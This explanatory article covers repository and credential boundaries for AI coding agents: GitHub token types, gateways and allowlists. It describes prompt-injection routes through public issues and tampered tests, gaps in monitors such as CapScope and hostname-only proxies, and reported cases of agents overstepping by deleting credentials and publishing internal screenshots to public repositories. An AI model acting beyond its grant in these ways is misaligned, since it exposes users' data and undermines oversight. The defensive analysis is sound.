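# Repository and workspace boundaries for AI coding agents

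## What a repository grant is and how an agent can exceed it

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools, which are programs that read and edit files, run shell commands or connect to a code-hosting service such as GitHub. A repository grant is the set of repositories, folders and operations that someone has allowed the agent to use for a task. The grant is usually narrow, often a single repository. The machine the agent runs on and the credentials it uses tend to give it access to much more, because they belong to a developer who works on many projects.

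A repository holds a project's files and the record of every change to them. A hosting service keeps a copy, along with the project's issues, which are discussion threads about bugs and requests. A checkout is a working copy of the files in a folder on someone's disk. A token is a secret string that the hosting service accepts as proof of permission. Anyone who presents it gets its access, which may cover one repository or everything an account can open.

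Suppose an organisation, acme, has a public repository, acme/site, and two private ones, acme/site-internal and acme/payroll. A developer has checked them out at /work/site, /work/site-internal and /work/payroll. She asks an agent to fix a broken link in the public site's footer and grants it access only to acme/site. But her token gives access to all three repositories, and her user account can read all three folders. This is a scope mismatch, which means a difference between what someone granted, what the agent can reach, and what it requests or needs. The agent crosses the boundary when it uses something outside the grant.

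### From the model's output to the file

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes the loop in which a coding agent runs. The model reads its context, which is the text collected so far, and emits a tool call consisting of a tool's name and concrete arguments. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, executes the call and appends the result to the context, which the model reads before proposing the next step. The model does not open files itself. For the footer repair, the first call might name the file-reading tool and the path /work/site/footer.html. The harness applies whatever checks its makers wrote and asks the operating system to open the path. The operating system checks that the developer's account may read the file and returns its contents.

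A request to the hosting service goes through more steps. To read an issue on acme/site, the model writes a call to a tool on an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. The call includes the repository's name and the issue's number. The harness passes the call to the MCP server, which attaches the developer's token and sends the request to the hosting service. The service checks the token before responding. If the model writes acme/payroll instead, the later steps are the same, and the service still responds because the token covers both repositories.

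How much this matters depends on what the agent may do without asking. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts coding systems into six levels of autonomy, numbered from zero. At level two, the agent proposes edits across files and can affect only the repository, after a person accepts the changes. At level three, it runs commands, tests and package installations, so it can also affect the developer's machine, the build server and any connected service. An agent can therefore exceed its repository grant from level three onward. At level four, a person reviews only the finished result, so nobody is watching the individual steps.

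### Where a boundary can stand

A boundary check decides whether a requested resource is inside the grant. The hosting service can check the credential by comparing the token with the repository in the request. The harness, or a gateway program between the agent and its tools, can inspect each call. The operating system can also check at the file system, by limiting which folders a process may open. Each of these checks has different information available, as four requests that all exceed the developer's grant illustrate.

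| Request | Credential check at the hosting service | Gateway or harness | File-system limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An MCP tool reads an issue in acme/payroll | Receives the repository's name; refuses if the token excludes it | Receives the name in the arguments; can refuse | Has no information about the remote repository |
| The file-reading tool opens a file in /work/payroll | Never receives the request | Receives the path; can refuse | Can refuse, if the limit covers the process that runs the tool |
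| A test script in /work/site opens the same file | Never receives the request | Receives only the command that starts the tests | Can refuse |
| A shell command pushes changes to acme/site-internal | Receives the repository and the operation; refuses if the token excludes it | Receives the command's text, which may not name the repository | Has no information about the remote repository |

The test script is hard for a gateway to control, as Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code's file rules cover its built-in file tools and the file commands it recognises in a shell, but not a Python or Node script that opens files itself. For such scripts, Anthropic refers readers to the sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a process whatever the process tries to do. Anthropic also notes that the sandbox is off by default and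 wraps only shell commands, so the built-in file tools run outside it and follow the permission rules. The University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code warns that the file tools and shell commands can reach the same files, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other.

Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, argue that many serious failures happen below the level of tool calls, so checks belong where the system resolves paths, starts processes and opens network connections. This is persuasive for folders but works less well for repositories on a hosting service, because a check on a network connection may reveal only which host the agent is contacting. According to Anthropic, the network proxy in Claude Code's sandbox compares the requested hostname with an allowlist (a list of permitted resources, with everything else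 refused) and does not inspect the encrypted traffic. All three acme repositories are at the same hostname, so a rule at that level can only allow all of them or none.

Course slides from UT Austin distinguish the boundary, which limits what the agent can touch even when it is wrong about what it is doing, from approval, which determines which actions must wait for a human decision. Approval protects acme/payroll only if the developer notices the word "payroll" in the prompt before accepting it.

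### Least privilege, ambient authority and the confused deputy

Narrow grants apply the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder stated in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It holds that every program and user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires. Their main reason was to limit damage from accidents and errors, rather than from attacks. They also advised designers to deny access by default and list what is permitted. A mistake in that list tends to block legitimate work, and someone soon complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows access that should have been refused, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

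Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent because its job is described in plain language. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent told to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. Under least privilege, the agent could open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in GitLab. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right set of permissions changes. By then the context may contain text written by strangers, which can mislead software that works out the new permissions from the whole context. Clearing the context first is safe, but it discards what the agent has learned. Granting access to all of acme/site to fix one broken link gives the agent more than least privilege would allow, but a person can state that grant in a few words and a program can check it.

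Agents usually have ambient authority, which Bouras and colleagues define as being able to act on a resource just by naming it. The agent working on the footer can read payroll data because its process runs under the developer's account and uses her token, though nobody decided that the task needed that data.

Ambient authority makes it possible for a program to become a confused deputy, tricked into using its own permissions for someone else. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler had permission to write in its home directory so that it could update a statistics file there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was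 lost. The compiler held authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given write.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use, so that a user could pass the compiler only a file that the user was entitled to write. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this property "no designation without authority". Systems that keep lists of who may use what cannot have this property, because names are shared and kept separate from permissions. Repository names work the same way: anyone on the internet can type "acme/payroll", but access depends on the token of the program that acts on the name.

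### Three causes of a crossing

Prompt injection is the closest modern parallel to Hardy's case. Someone places text in material the agent reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Because acme/site is public, a stranger may be able to open an issue there to request a file from acme/payroll, which the agent is authorized to read and the stranger is not. The GitHub MCP leak of 2025 followed this pattern. Bouras and colleagues list other channels: a project's README, instruction files that the harness loads automatically, skill files (reusable prompt templates), comments in source code and the output of commands. In their opening example, a tampered test prints an official-looking note that a signing key has changed, along with a seemingly permissible request for the agent to replace the key in an ordinary source file.

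The second cause is a mistake about the target. The developer says "the site repo" and the agent picks acme/site-internal, or it runs a command while its shell is still in the wrong folder. Similar names can cause errors in software too. A check that compares only how paths begin would treat /work/site-internal as part of /work/site, and a flaw in Claude Code arose from this kind of comparison. It is hard to say how often models confuse repositories, because Bouras and colleagues count injected effects, and the main benchmark of unrequested actions does not separate a wrong target from a task taken too far.

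In the third case the agent knows where it is and goes further to finish the job. For example, a test of acme/site fails because a module is missing, and the agent fetches a copy from /work/site-internal. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of such behaviour, with 500 harmless tasks and about 7,500 runs on four agent products. In one task the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only copy of a set of production credentials. Three of the four products deleted the credentials. The benchmark counts an action as overeager if the prompt did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changed something or read from a place marked beforehand as sensitive. An unrequested look into acme/site-internal would therefore count only if someone had marked it as sensitive, so the benchmark's rates may understate how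 often agents cross a boundary just by reading. The scenarios also concern files and settings more than whole repositories.

The harness made a large difference to the overeager rate in these runs. The rate was 0.2–4.5% in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, and 5.4–27.7% in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Sonnet 4.6 alone ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the harness.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a boundary

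The simplest precaution is to write "work only in acme/site" in the prompt, and it does help. Qu and colleagues ran paired versions of their tasks on Claude Code, identical except for a block of text stating what the user had authorised. The overeager rate was 0.0% with the statement and 17.1% without it. Removing the statement raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points on every base model that the products shared. However, the true rate with the statement may be above zero. The reported p-value of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ is what the exact test gives for thirteen differing pairs, all in one direction. At a rate of 17.1%, that would imply about 76 pairs, and no failures in 76 runs is still compatible with a true rate near 4%. Qu and colleagues also suspect that the agent was matching the wording of the statement and had stopped inferring limits from the task.

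Those tasks also involved no attacker. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why language models are hard to defend against one. Programmers can permanently fix SQL injection because a database can keep commands apart from data. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, and the developer's rule and the stranger's issue arrive in the same stream. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that training or filtering will ever fully solve the problem. He advises constraining the system's actions with safeguards that do not depend on a model. He also repeats a rule of thumb from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. An agent reading a public issue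 on acme/site would then have a stranger's access, which excludes both private repositories.

Christodorescu and colleagues object that even a guard that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests lets 1% through, and an attacker can search for inputs that fall in that 1%. According to Anthropic's documentation, the Claude Code program, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Instructions in a prompt shape what the model attempts, but they don't change what the program allows.

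A check that can reliably enforce a repository grant is called a reference monitor, an idea from US Air Force studies of trusted systems in the early 1970s. Every access must pass through it, the programs it governs must be unable to alter it, and it must be simple enough for people to verify. An instruction in a prompt meets none of these conditions, because the harness can execute a tool call even if the model ignores the instruction, other text can override it, and nobody can prove how the model will interpret it.

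Bouras and colleagues built a monitor of this kind, CapScope, into a harness. Before the agent reads any file, a separate model call receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code validates the prediction and fixes it as the limit on what the agent may use. When the agent delegates work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent gets only a subset of these permissions, so the one that runs the tests cannot edit source code. The harness then checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it. CapScope and three alternatives, which gave the agents ambient authority or one policy for all of them, were each tested in 75 runs of a repair workflow with planted instructions. The injected action took place in 3 runs under CapScope and in 33 to 47 under each alternative. CapScope completed 68 repairs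 and the alternatives 68 to 72, so the protection had little effect on repair completion in these five Python tasks.

The monitor controls only the requests it can interpret. CapScope allows search and listing commands such as grep and find, even on paths outside an agent's permitted folders, and its makers state that it does not protect confidentiality. An agent that CapScope confines to /work/site could still search /work/payroll from the shell.

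## Limiting a credential to chosen repositories

GitHub checks the agent's token on every request. If the developer chooses a token that excludes acme/payroll, the agent can't access that remote repository, whether it uses an MCP tool, a test script or a shell command.

### Four kinds of GitHub credential

A developer can create a personal access token and use it in place of a password, on the command line or in programs that send requests to GitHub. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes two types. A classic token covers every repository in her personal account and in the organisations she has access to. She can restrict its operations through settings called scopes, but she cannot limit it to chosen repositories. A fine-grained token works only with repositories owned by one person or one organisation, and she can narrow it to a list of them. She also chooses its permissions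 individually, such as letting it read files but not change them. Neither type lets an agent do anything on GitHub that the developer could not do herself.

A GitHub App is a program registered with GitHub that can act under its own identity. Someone with authority over an account installs the app there and chooses which repositories it may use. The app then requests short-lived installation tokens. GitHub's *Generación de un token de acceso de instalación para una aplicación* describes the procedure.

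GitHub also issues a token to every job in GitHub Actions, its system for automated tasks such as running tests. GitHub limits the token to the repository that contains the workflow, the file that defines the job.

| Credential | Who issues it | Repository selection | Lifetime | Remaining access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal access token | The developer | None | Until the expiry date, if she sets one; GitHub removes it after a year without use | Every repository her account can open, within the token's scopes |
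| Fine-grained personal access token | The developer, sometimes with an organisation's approval | One owner, then all or some of that owner's repositories | Until the expiry date; unlimited if she chooses, unless the organisation sets a maximum | The selected repositories, plus every public repository for reading |
| GitHub App installation token | GitHub, when the app asks | Up to 500 named repositories from those in the installation | One hour | Every repository in the installation, if the app names none |
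| Workflow job token | GitHub, at the start of each job | Always the workflow's own repository | Until the job ends; at most 6 hours on GitHub's machines and 24 on the organisation's own | Other resources in the same repository, within the token's permissions |

Classic tokens remain in use partly because fine-grained tokens cannot yet replace them everywhere. A developer cannot use a fine-grained token to contribute to a public repository where she is not a member, to work on an organisation's repository as an outside collaborator, or to work with several organisations at once. Suppose the broken footer comes from a bug in an open-source library, and she wants the agent to write a fix directly to the library's repository. She would need a classic token, which would also give the agent access to acme/payroll. GitHub says it intends to close these gaps.

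When GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained tokens, it noted that administrators had no control over how people used classic ones. Organisation owners can now restrict classic tokens and require approval for fine-grained ones. Until an administrator reviews a fine-grained token that needs approval, it can read only public resources.

Ideally each task would have its own token, but a developer could not keep that up by hand. GitHub limits each person to 50 fine-grained tokens. Teams can share a link that fills in a new token's permissions. A token made this way lasts 30 days unless the link sets another period or the organisation's limit is shorter, so one made for an afternoon's repair could easily keep working for weeks. For automation, GitHub recommends apps, which can request a new token for each task.

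### Issuing a token for a single repository

Suppose acme runs its own agent service, registered as a GitHub App. An administrator has installed the app on acme/site and acme/site-internal, but not on acme/payroll. When the developer asks the service to repair the footer, it gets a token as follows.

1. It creates a JSON web token, a short signed message that proves to GitHub which app is asking.
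2. It finds the ID of the installation. The service can look this up from the name of a repository, a user or an organisation.
3. It sends GitHub a request for an access token, with the signed message attached. The request lists the repository "site", either by name or by numeric identifier, and the permissions needed for the repair.
4. GitHub returns the token, its expiry time, its permissions and the repositories it covers. The service cannot obtain a token for acme/payroll this way, because the installation does not include it, and it cannot obtain permissions that the app lacks.

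The list of repositories in the third step is optional. If the service omits it, GitHub issues a token for every repository in the installation, which here includes acme/site-internal. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to deny access by default. A programmer who forgets the list may never notice the extra access, because the token works and the repair succeeds. The response to the fourth step lists the repositories the token covers, where applicable, so the service can compare that list with the grant before it starts the agent.

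According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting the REST API*, if an agent uses a token limited to acme/site to request a file in the private repository acme/site-internal, GitHub returns "404 Not Found" instead of "403 Forbidden" to avoid confirming that the repository exists. Similarly, when an app lists an organisation's repositories, GitHub returns only those that the app's installation covers.

GitHub's errors are more informative when the token covers the repository but not the operation. The message then says that the resource is not accessible to the app, and a response header lists the permissions that would be enough. When the token does not cover the repository, GitHub returns the same 404 as for a misspelt address or a stray slash at the end of a correct one. The agent therefore cannot tell whether it mistyped the address or lacks access, and it may reasonably try another spelling or another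 tool. A harness with a record of the grant could explain the failure, which might save some of the searching.

### Job tokens in agent workflows

A workflow's job token is an installation token too. When someone turns on GitHub Actions for a repository, GitHub installs an app on that repository alone, and each job gets a token from that app. The token is therefore limited to the repository without anyone having to select it. To prevent endless loops, GitHub also ignores most events that the token causes, except for two event types meant for starting workflows deliberately. For example, code pushed by one job with this token does not start another workflow.

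GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running coding agents as workflow jobs, can use these tokens. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* explains that an agent's GitHub tools can by default read the current repository and all public ones, if the network firewall permits. To let them read another private repository, the workflow's author has to supply a personal access token or set up a GitHub App. An allowlist setting can restrict the tools to particular repositories, but if the author omits it, the tools can use everything the new token covers. For example, an author who adds her classic token so that an agent can read one shared library also gives the agent's tools access to all her other repositories. GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* recommends apps for work across repositories because their tokens rotate automatically and allow finer limits.

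GitLab, a competing service, places more of the control in the project being accessed. Its job token has the permissions of the person who started the job, and each project has an allowlist of other projects whose job tokens may access it. The people in charge of the payroll project could therefore block jobs from the site project even when the person who started the job has access to both. GitLab can also give an agent a composite identity, which links a service account to the person who made the request, so the agent can do only what both are allowed to do.

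### How hosted agents tie a session to a repository

Many coding agents now run on their maker's computers. The user picks a repository and describes the task, and the service prepares a virtual machine, a simulated computer it can discard afterwards. In Anthropic's hosted version of Claude Code, the service clones the repository into the machine and sets the level of internet access. The agent then does the task and pushes a branch, a separate line of changes, for the user to review. GitHub's Copilot coding agent and OpenAI's Codex also work on a copy of a chosen repository in an environment that the maker runs.

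The credential behind a session determines whether the agent can fetch a second repository, so a session with only one repository cloned on the machine can be less confined than it looks.

A user can connect GitHub to Claude Code by authorising Anthropic's GitHub App in the browser or by running a command that copies the token of gh, GitHub's command-line tool, to her Claude account. The September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* states that either method lets a session use any repository the connected GitHub account can see. Installing the app on a repository enables features such as automatic repair of pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review), but Anthropic writes that it "is not a session-level access control". A session started for acme/site could therefore also fetch acme/payroll if her GitHub account can see it.

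Anthropic's product announcement, *Claude Code on the web*, had promised a proxy service that ensures Claude "can only access authorized repositories". The two statements agree only if "authorized" means every repository the account can open, and a reader could easily have expected a narrower meaning. Anthropic advises teams that want a tighter limit to set it on GitHub, by limiting which repositories the connected accounts belong to. For acme, that could mean a separate account that can open acme/site and no other private repository.

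Other makers rely more on the app's installation. According to Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions*, its agent uses two kinds of token, and it clones, commits and pushes with a user access token. That token is limited by both the user's permissions on the repository and the app's, and the narrower of the two applies. GitHub requires both the app and the user to have access to the repository. If nobody has installed the app on acme/payroll, the agent cannot use the developer's access to it.

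Cursor's *Secrets & Network* asks users to grant its GitHub App read and write access to the repositories they want to edit, and the service clones them through the app. This selection applies to the whole installation, so two sessions working on different repositories could still both have access to every selected repository, unless Cursor also limits each token to one repository when requesting it. A separate control lets a company reserve its organisation on GitHub or GitLab so that only its own teams can start cloud agents there, but it doesn't limit what else an agent can access once started.

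Leaving a repository out of an app's installation doesn't necessarily keep its contents out of the cloud. If the developer starts a cloud session from a folder whose repository lacks the Claude GitHub App, Claude Code uploads a copy of the local repository. The copy normally includes the history of all branches and any uncommitted changes to tracked files. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code omits uncommitted changes to files with names typical of keys or passwords, but on native Windows it uploads them. If she starts the session while her shell is still in /work/payroll, she uploads the wrong repository, and the upload doesn't need a GitHub token.

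Claude Code checks the repository when a user continues a cloud session in her own terminal. She must start from a checkout of the same repository, or she gets an error that names both repositories. If Claude Code cannot identify the server from the checkout's settings, it asks her to confirm.

An agent limited to one repository can still cause effects elsewhere. When Claude answers review comments as part of its automatic repairs, the replies appear under the user's GitHub account. Anthropic warns that these replies can trigger automation that some teams have set up to react to comments, for example by deploying infrastructure. It suggests turning automatic repairs off where comments can trigger such actions.

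### Keeping the credential outside the agent's machine

On a laptop, the agent's shell may be able to read the token. A planted instruction could then make the agent copy the token into a public comment, where a stranger could use it until it expires. A credential proxy removes this risk by storing the token on another machine.

In sessions on Anthropic's infrastructure, the user's GitHub credentials stay encrypted on Anthropic's servers and never enter the virtual machine. When the agent pushes its branch, the request leaves the machine without the real credential. A proxy then adds the credential and forwards the request to GitHub, which checks it as usual. Anthropic's *Cloud environments* describes a similar arrangement for network secrets. The service adds them to matching requests after the requests leave the session, so the session can use the secrets without seeing them. Organisations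 that host the sessions themselves must supply their own git credentials and cannot use network secrets.

The proxy stops the agent from leaking the token, but the agent can still use it. If a stranger posts an issue on acme/site that gets the agent to request a file from acme/payroll, a proxy that only attaches credentials will attach one to that request too. The proxy is then a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. It needs a token limited to the chosen repositories, or it has to block some requests itself.

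NVIDIA's guide to OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, includes an example proxy policy that lets Claude Code read from GitHub's API but blocks writes. One logged refusal shows the attempted operation and the full path, including the organisation and repository. This policy decides by operation, but a proxy that can read the path has the information to decide by repository too. The proxy in Claude Code's local sandbox lacks that information because it uses only the hostname.

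### What a narrow token leaves open

An agent with a fine-grained token for acme/site alone can still read every public repository on GitHub. This doesn't reveal any of acme's secrets, since anyone can read those repositories, but any of them may contain a prompt injection. The token limits what an injected instruction can do without reducing the agent's exposure to such instructions.

The laptop may also hold other credentials. GitHub recommends that command-line users sign in through gh or a credential manager instead of creating a token. A developer who followed that advice probably has a stored login with wide access. If she then configures the MCP server with a token limited to acme/site, the agent's shell can still run gh under her full login. The narrow token restricts the agent to that repository only if the agent's processes can't use any other credential.

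A broad login may also let an agent create new repositories. The security company Glow reported many such cases on 29 September 2026 in *PixelLeak*, which describes more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations published in more than 900 public GitHub repositories. In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository that an employee had created under their own username.

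Each case that Glow investigated began with a developer's ordinary request for an agent to show that a visual change worked. Reviewers wanted before-and-after pictures, but GitHub's image upload worked only in the browser, and the agents used the command line. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) describes agents that first tried a private repository in the developer's account, then created a public one when the upload failed or the reviewers could not open the images.

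At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, an agent verified a fix to an internal billing screen and then published screenshots containing a utility company's billing records. The security team missed this because the agent ran on an employee's laptop and the new repository was outside the manufacturer's GitHub organisation. The images were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer. At a software vendor, agents began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, over a dozen of them had saved the method as a skill to use on every development ticket. They went on to upload more than a thousand screenshots and recordings, some of features weeks or months from release.

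About a third of the affected organisations had developers using gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. At several large organisations, the agent found the tool by itself. In other cases a developer may have chosen it, so the totals probably include some exposures where the agent only followed an established habit.

Glow also reproduced the behaviour in a laboratory. Its researchers asked Claude Code, running Opus 5, to change the colour of a header in a private Minesweeper project and show the result. The agent reasoned that GitHub fetches the images in a pull request anonymously, so reviewers would see a broken image if the picture were in a private repository. It also believed that the page's own file was the only one it could leave in the repository. It concluded that it had to host the pictures elsewhere, and created a public repository for them.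 Its account of the image problem was plausible, but it overlooked the option of telling the developer that it could not attach the pictures. Nobody had planted an instruction, so this was a case of an agent going further than asked to finish the job.

The reproduction shows that a recent model can take this step unprompted, but Glow describes only a single run, which doesn't establish how often this happens. The larger figures also call for caution because Glow sells security products for the kind of machine involved. Mynavi News notes that Glow has not published how it found and counted the images, or any finding on whether outsiders downloaded them. TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* gives a more exact count of 343 organisations, though Glow believes others are affected too.

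GitHub removed the immediate obstacle in version 2.99.0 of gh, released on 1 September 2026, which can attach files to pull requests, issues and comments. Coding agents with write access to the repository can use the feature. It does not work with GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition that companies run on their own machines, so agents there still face the obstacle.

A narrower token would probably have prevented many of these leaks. To create a repository in a developer's personal account, an agent needs a credential that works for that account, and a fine-grained token with acme as its owner gives no control over what the account owns. Such a token also can't create gists, the small file collections that Glow advises companies to search for leaked images, because GitHub offers the gist permission only when the user is the token's owner. An agent with that token and no other login could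 not have published the pictures under the developer's name and would have had to tell her it was stuck.

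## Checking each request against a list of repositories

A token limited to acme/site would keep the agent out of acme/payroll, but the developer can't always use one. Some jobs need a classic token, and a team may share one GitHub App among many workflows. When the token covers more repositories than the developer has granted, a gateway can compare each request with a list of permitted repositories before passing it to GitHub.

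### The check as an algorithm

For a call to a GitHub tool, the gateway works through five steps.

1. It receives the tool's name and arguments.
2. It finds the repository that the call concerns, usually from an owner and a name in the arguments.
3. It puts the name in a standard form, such as "acme/site" in lower case with no web address in front, and rejects a name that doesn't fit.
4. It compares the result with the allowlist.
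5. It forwards the call, refuses it, or forwards it and filters the response by removing items that the agent may not have.

The third step is necessary because GitHub treats Acme/Site and acme/site as the same repository, though it doesn't help when someone has renamed one.

The second step can fail for several reasons. A search for "footer" across the whole organisation names no repository, and its results may come from all three. A request for the developer's own profile doesn't concern a repository. A call may name a repository in a place the gateway's makers didn't think to check. In each case the gateway has no name to compare, so it needs a rule for what to do next.

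A cautious gateway keeps a short list of operations that never concern a repository and forwards those. It can also forward a search and then filter the results by repository, since each result belongs to one. It refuses everything else, following Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to deny access by default. Filtering works only for reads. Hiding GitHub's response from the agent doesn't undo the creation of an issue in the wrong repository, so the gateway has to refuse any write whose target it can't identify.

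The gateway must also send the same request it checked. Many gateways build a new HTTP request from a tool's arguments. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open-source agent software, warns that these gateways must keep each argument in the field that the tool's definition declares. Otherwise, the text of one argument could change another part of the request after the check.

### Limiting what the agent reads

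GitHub Agentic Workflows includes a gateway of this kind. GitHub (2026) announced the product's public preview on 11 June. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, the agent runs in one container (a group of processes isolated from the rest of the machine) and the gateway in another. The gateway starts the MCP servers and is the only component that holds their credentials. GitHub's engineers designed this setup assuming that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't.

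The workflow's author controls reading with a setting called allowed-repos. GitHub accepts these values:

| Value | Repositories the GitHub tools may read |
|---|---|
| "all" | Every repository the token can open |
| "public" | Public repositories only |
| "current" | The repository where the workflow runs |
| "acme/site" | That repository alone |
| "acme/*" | Every repository that acme owns |
| "acme/site*" | Every acme repository whose name starts with "site", including acme/site-internal |

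An author can list several names and patterns together. All of them must be in lower case, and a wildcard can appear only at the end of the repository's name.

The default is "all", according to GitHub. Without extra credentials, this covers only the current repository and public ones. But once the author adds a token, a reviewer can't tell from the workflow file which other private repositories the agent can read.

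According to *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, filtering can narrow access to GitHub data but never expand it, so the setting can't give an agent access that its token lacks. The agent can read a private repository through these tools only if both the token and the list cover it. If an author lists the private repository acme/payroll but supplies a token for acme/site alone, the agent still can't read acme/payroll.

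Anyone who sets allowed-repos must also set min-integrity, the minimum level of trust for each issue, comment or pull request. GitHub defines four levels that an author can choose:

- "Merged" admits only merged pull requests and commits in the default branch.
- "Approved" adds items by the repository's owners, members and collaborators.
- "Unapproved" adds items by other contributors.
- "None" admits items from everyone else too.

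The gateway works out the level of each item in a response and removes those below the minimum before the model reads them.

Authors can also make exceptions for particular people or labels, which the gateway applies in a fixed order. It always removes items by blocked users. A refusal label lowers an item to "none", even if a trusted user wrote it. A trusted author or an approval label can raise an item to "approved" only after those two checks. If a maintainer puts an approval label on a stranger's issue without reading it closely, any planted instruction in it reaches the agent.

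On a public repository such as acme/site, GitHub applies the "approved" minimum even if the author doesn't set one, so the gateway would remove a stranger's issue asking for payroll data. Only the repository list or the token can keep the agent out of acme/payroll itself, because every item in a private repository counts as approved and so passes the trust check.

When the gateway removes an item, it logs the tool, the item's author and the reason, but it doesn't tell the agent, which just receives a shorter list. If a stranger has already reported the broken footer, the agent may find no such report and open a duplicate.

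The list also covers only the GitHub tools. A workflow's author can have it check out other repositories into the agent's workspace, where the agent reads the files from disk without calling the gateway. GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* applies these rules only to GitHub's own MCP server. If acme also connected a server for searching a copy of its source code, allowed-repos would not limit that search.

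### Limiting what the agent writes

The agent has read-only permissions. To open an issue or a pull request, it calls a separate "safe outputs" server, which records the request in a file. After the agent exits, another job with write permission reads the file and determines which requests to carry out.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, sets the order of the steps the job takes before it contacts GitHub. The job first checks that each request has the right structure and that the agent hasn't exceeded the limit for that kind of operation. If the limit is three issues and the agent asked for five, the job rejects all five. It then removes unsafe content and links to unpermitted domains from the text. Next it compares the target repository with the allowlist and rejects a mismatch with the error code E004. Finally it resolves references to items that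 don't exist yet, for example when the agent comments on an issue from the same batch.

Because the agent has already stopped, it can't respond to a rejection by trying another repository, as it might after a 404. It also can't correct an honest mistake, so if it misspells a name, the team has to run it again.

By default, a safe output goes to the workflow's own repository. The workflow's author can name a different one with target-repo, for example to collect all bug reports in a tracking repository. To let the agent choose between repositories, the author adds a list called allowed-repos under that type of output. This list is separate from the setting of the same name for reading. The agent can always use the default destination as well as the listed ones.

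If the author sets target-repo to "*", the agent can name any repository in its request. GitHub suggests this setting for workflows that sort issues into repositories not known in advance. The author can still limit the kind and number of operations, but the write token then determines which repositories the agent can write to. With the developer's classic token, the agent could open an issue in acme/payroll or any other repository where she can open one.

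A GitHub App can restore a limit on where these writes go, because GitHub requires the workflow to request a token for exactly the repositories that the workflow's author lists for the app. If the author sets target-repo to "*" but lists three repositories for the app, GitHub will refuse to let the agent write to any other private repository. If she enters "*" for the app as well, the token covers the whole installation. She can also give each kind of output its own app, so that the credential for comments can't start other workflows.

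The comparison is stricter for writes than for reads. Names must match exactly, including capital letters, so a difference in capitals can block a legitimate write but can't allow a forbidden one. The draft excludes wildcards from the lists, so "*" as a target has to be handled as a special case.

The author can also set a general list for all outputs, called allowed-github-references. A list set for one kind of output replaces the general list for that kind. Suppose the general list contains only acme/site-internal, while the list for issues contains only acme/payroll. The agent can then open issues in acme/payroll, and an administrator who reads only the general list would not know.

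The draft, dated 1 October 2026, is inconsistent about what happens when there is no list. One passage requires the job to reject every write to another repository. Another makes an empty general list the default and describes it as imposing no restrictions between repositories. The first rule is safer, but an author can rely on it only if GitHub's software follows it. Writing out the list avoids this uncertainty for any repository the agent has a reason to use.

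The repository is harder to identify when a request pushes code. To update a pull request in another repository, the workflow needs a local checkout of that repository, and each checkout stores the address of its remote repository in a settings file. The agent can write to the workspace, so it can create or alter this file. A job that trusted the file could mistake one repository's folder for another's.

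GitHub therefore has the job first consult a record of the declared checkouts, which is made before the agent starts. The job searches the workspace only if that record is not enough, and it checks the target against the allowlist before using what it finds. GitHub acknowledges three remaining risks. A false address can still lead the job to push from a different folder, so the agent controls the content of the push. A folder inside the workspace can contain a link file that points to git data outside it. The push also uses the remote name stored in the checkout, instead of an address rebuilt from the name that passed the check. GitHub recommends declaring checkouts, listing targets explicitly, and relying on review and branch protection in the receiving repository.

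### Covering the command line

An agent with a shell can run gh, which sends requests to GitHub without making an MCP call. The repository list would then have no effect unless something else enforced it. Using gh this way is ordinary in Agentic Workflows. The default access mode runs an MCP server inside the job, but the gh-proxy mode gives the agent an already signed-in gh command and starts no GitHub MCP server. GitHub prefers gh-proxy for its speed and lists it as the recommended mode in its glossary.

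The gateway program can therefore also run as an HTTP proxy. According to GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026), the proxy translates about 25 REST URL patterns, as well as GraphQL queries, into the names of the equivalent MCP tools, then applies the same rules. Each REST resource has its own URL, so the path of a request for acme/site's issues contains both "acme" and "site". GraphQL requests all go to a single URL, so the proxy has to read the query in the body to find the repository.

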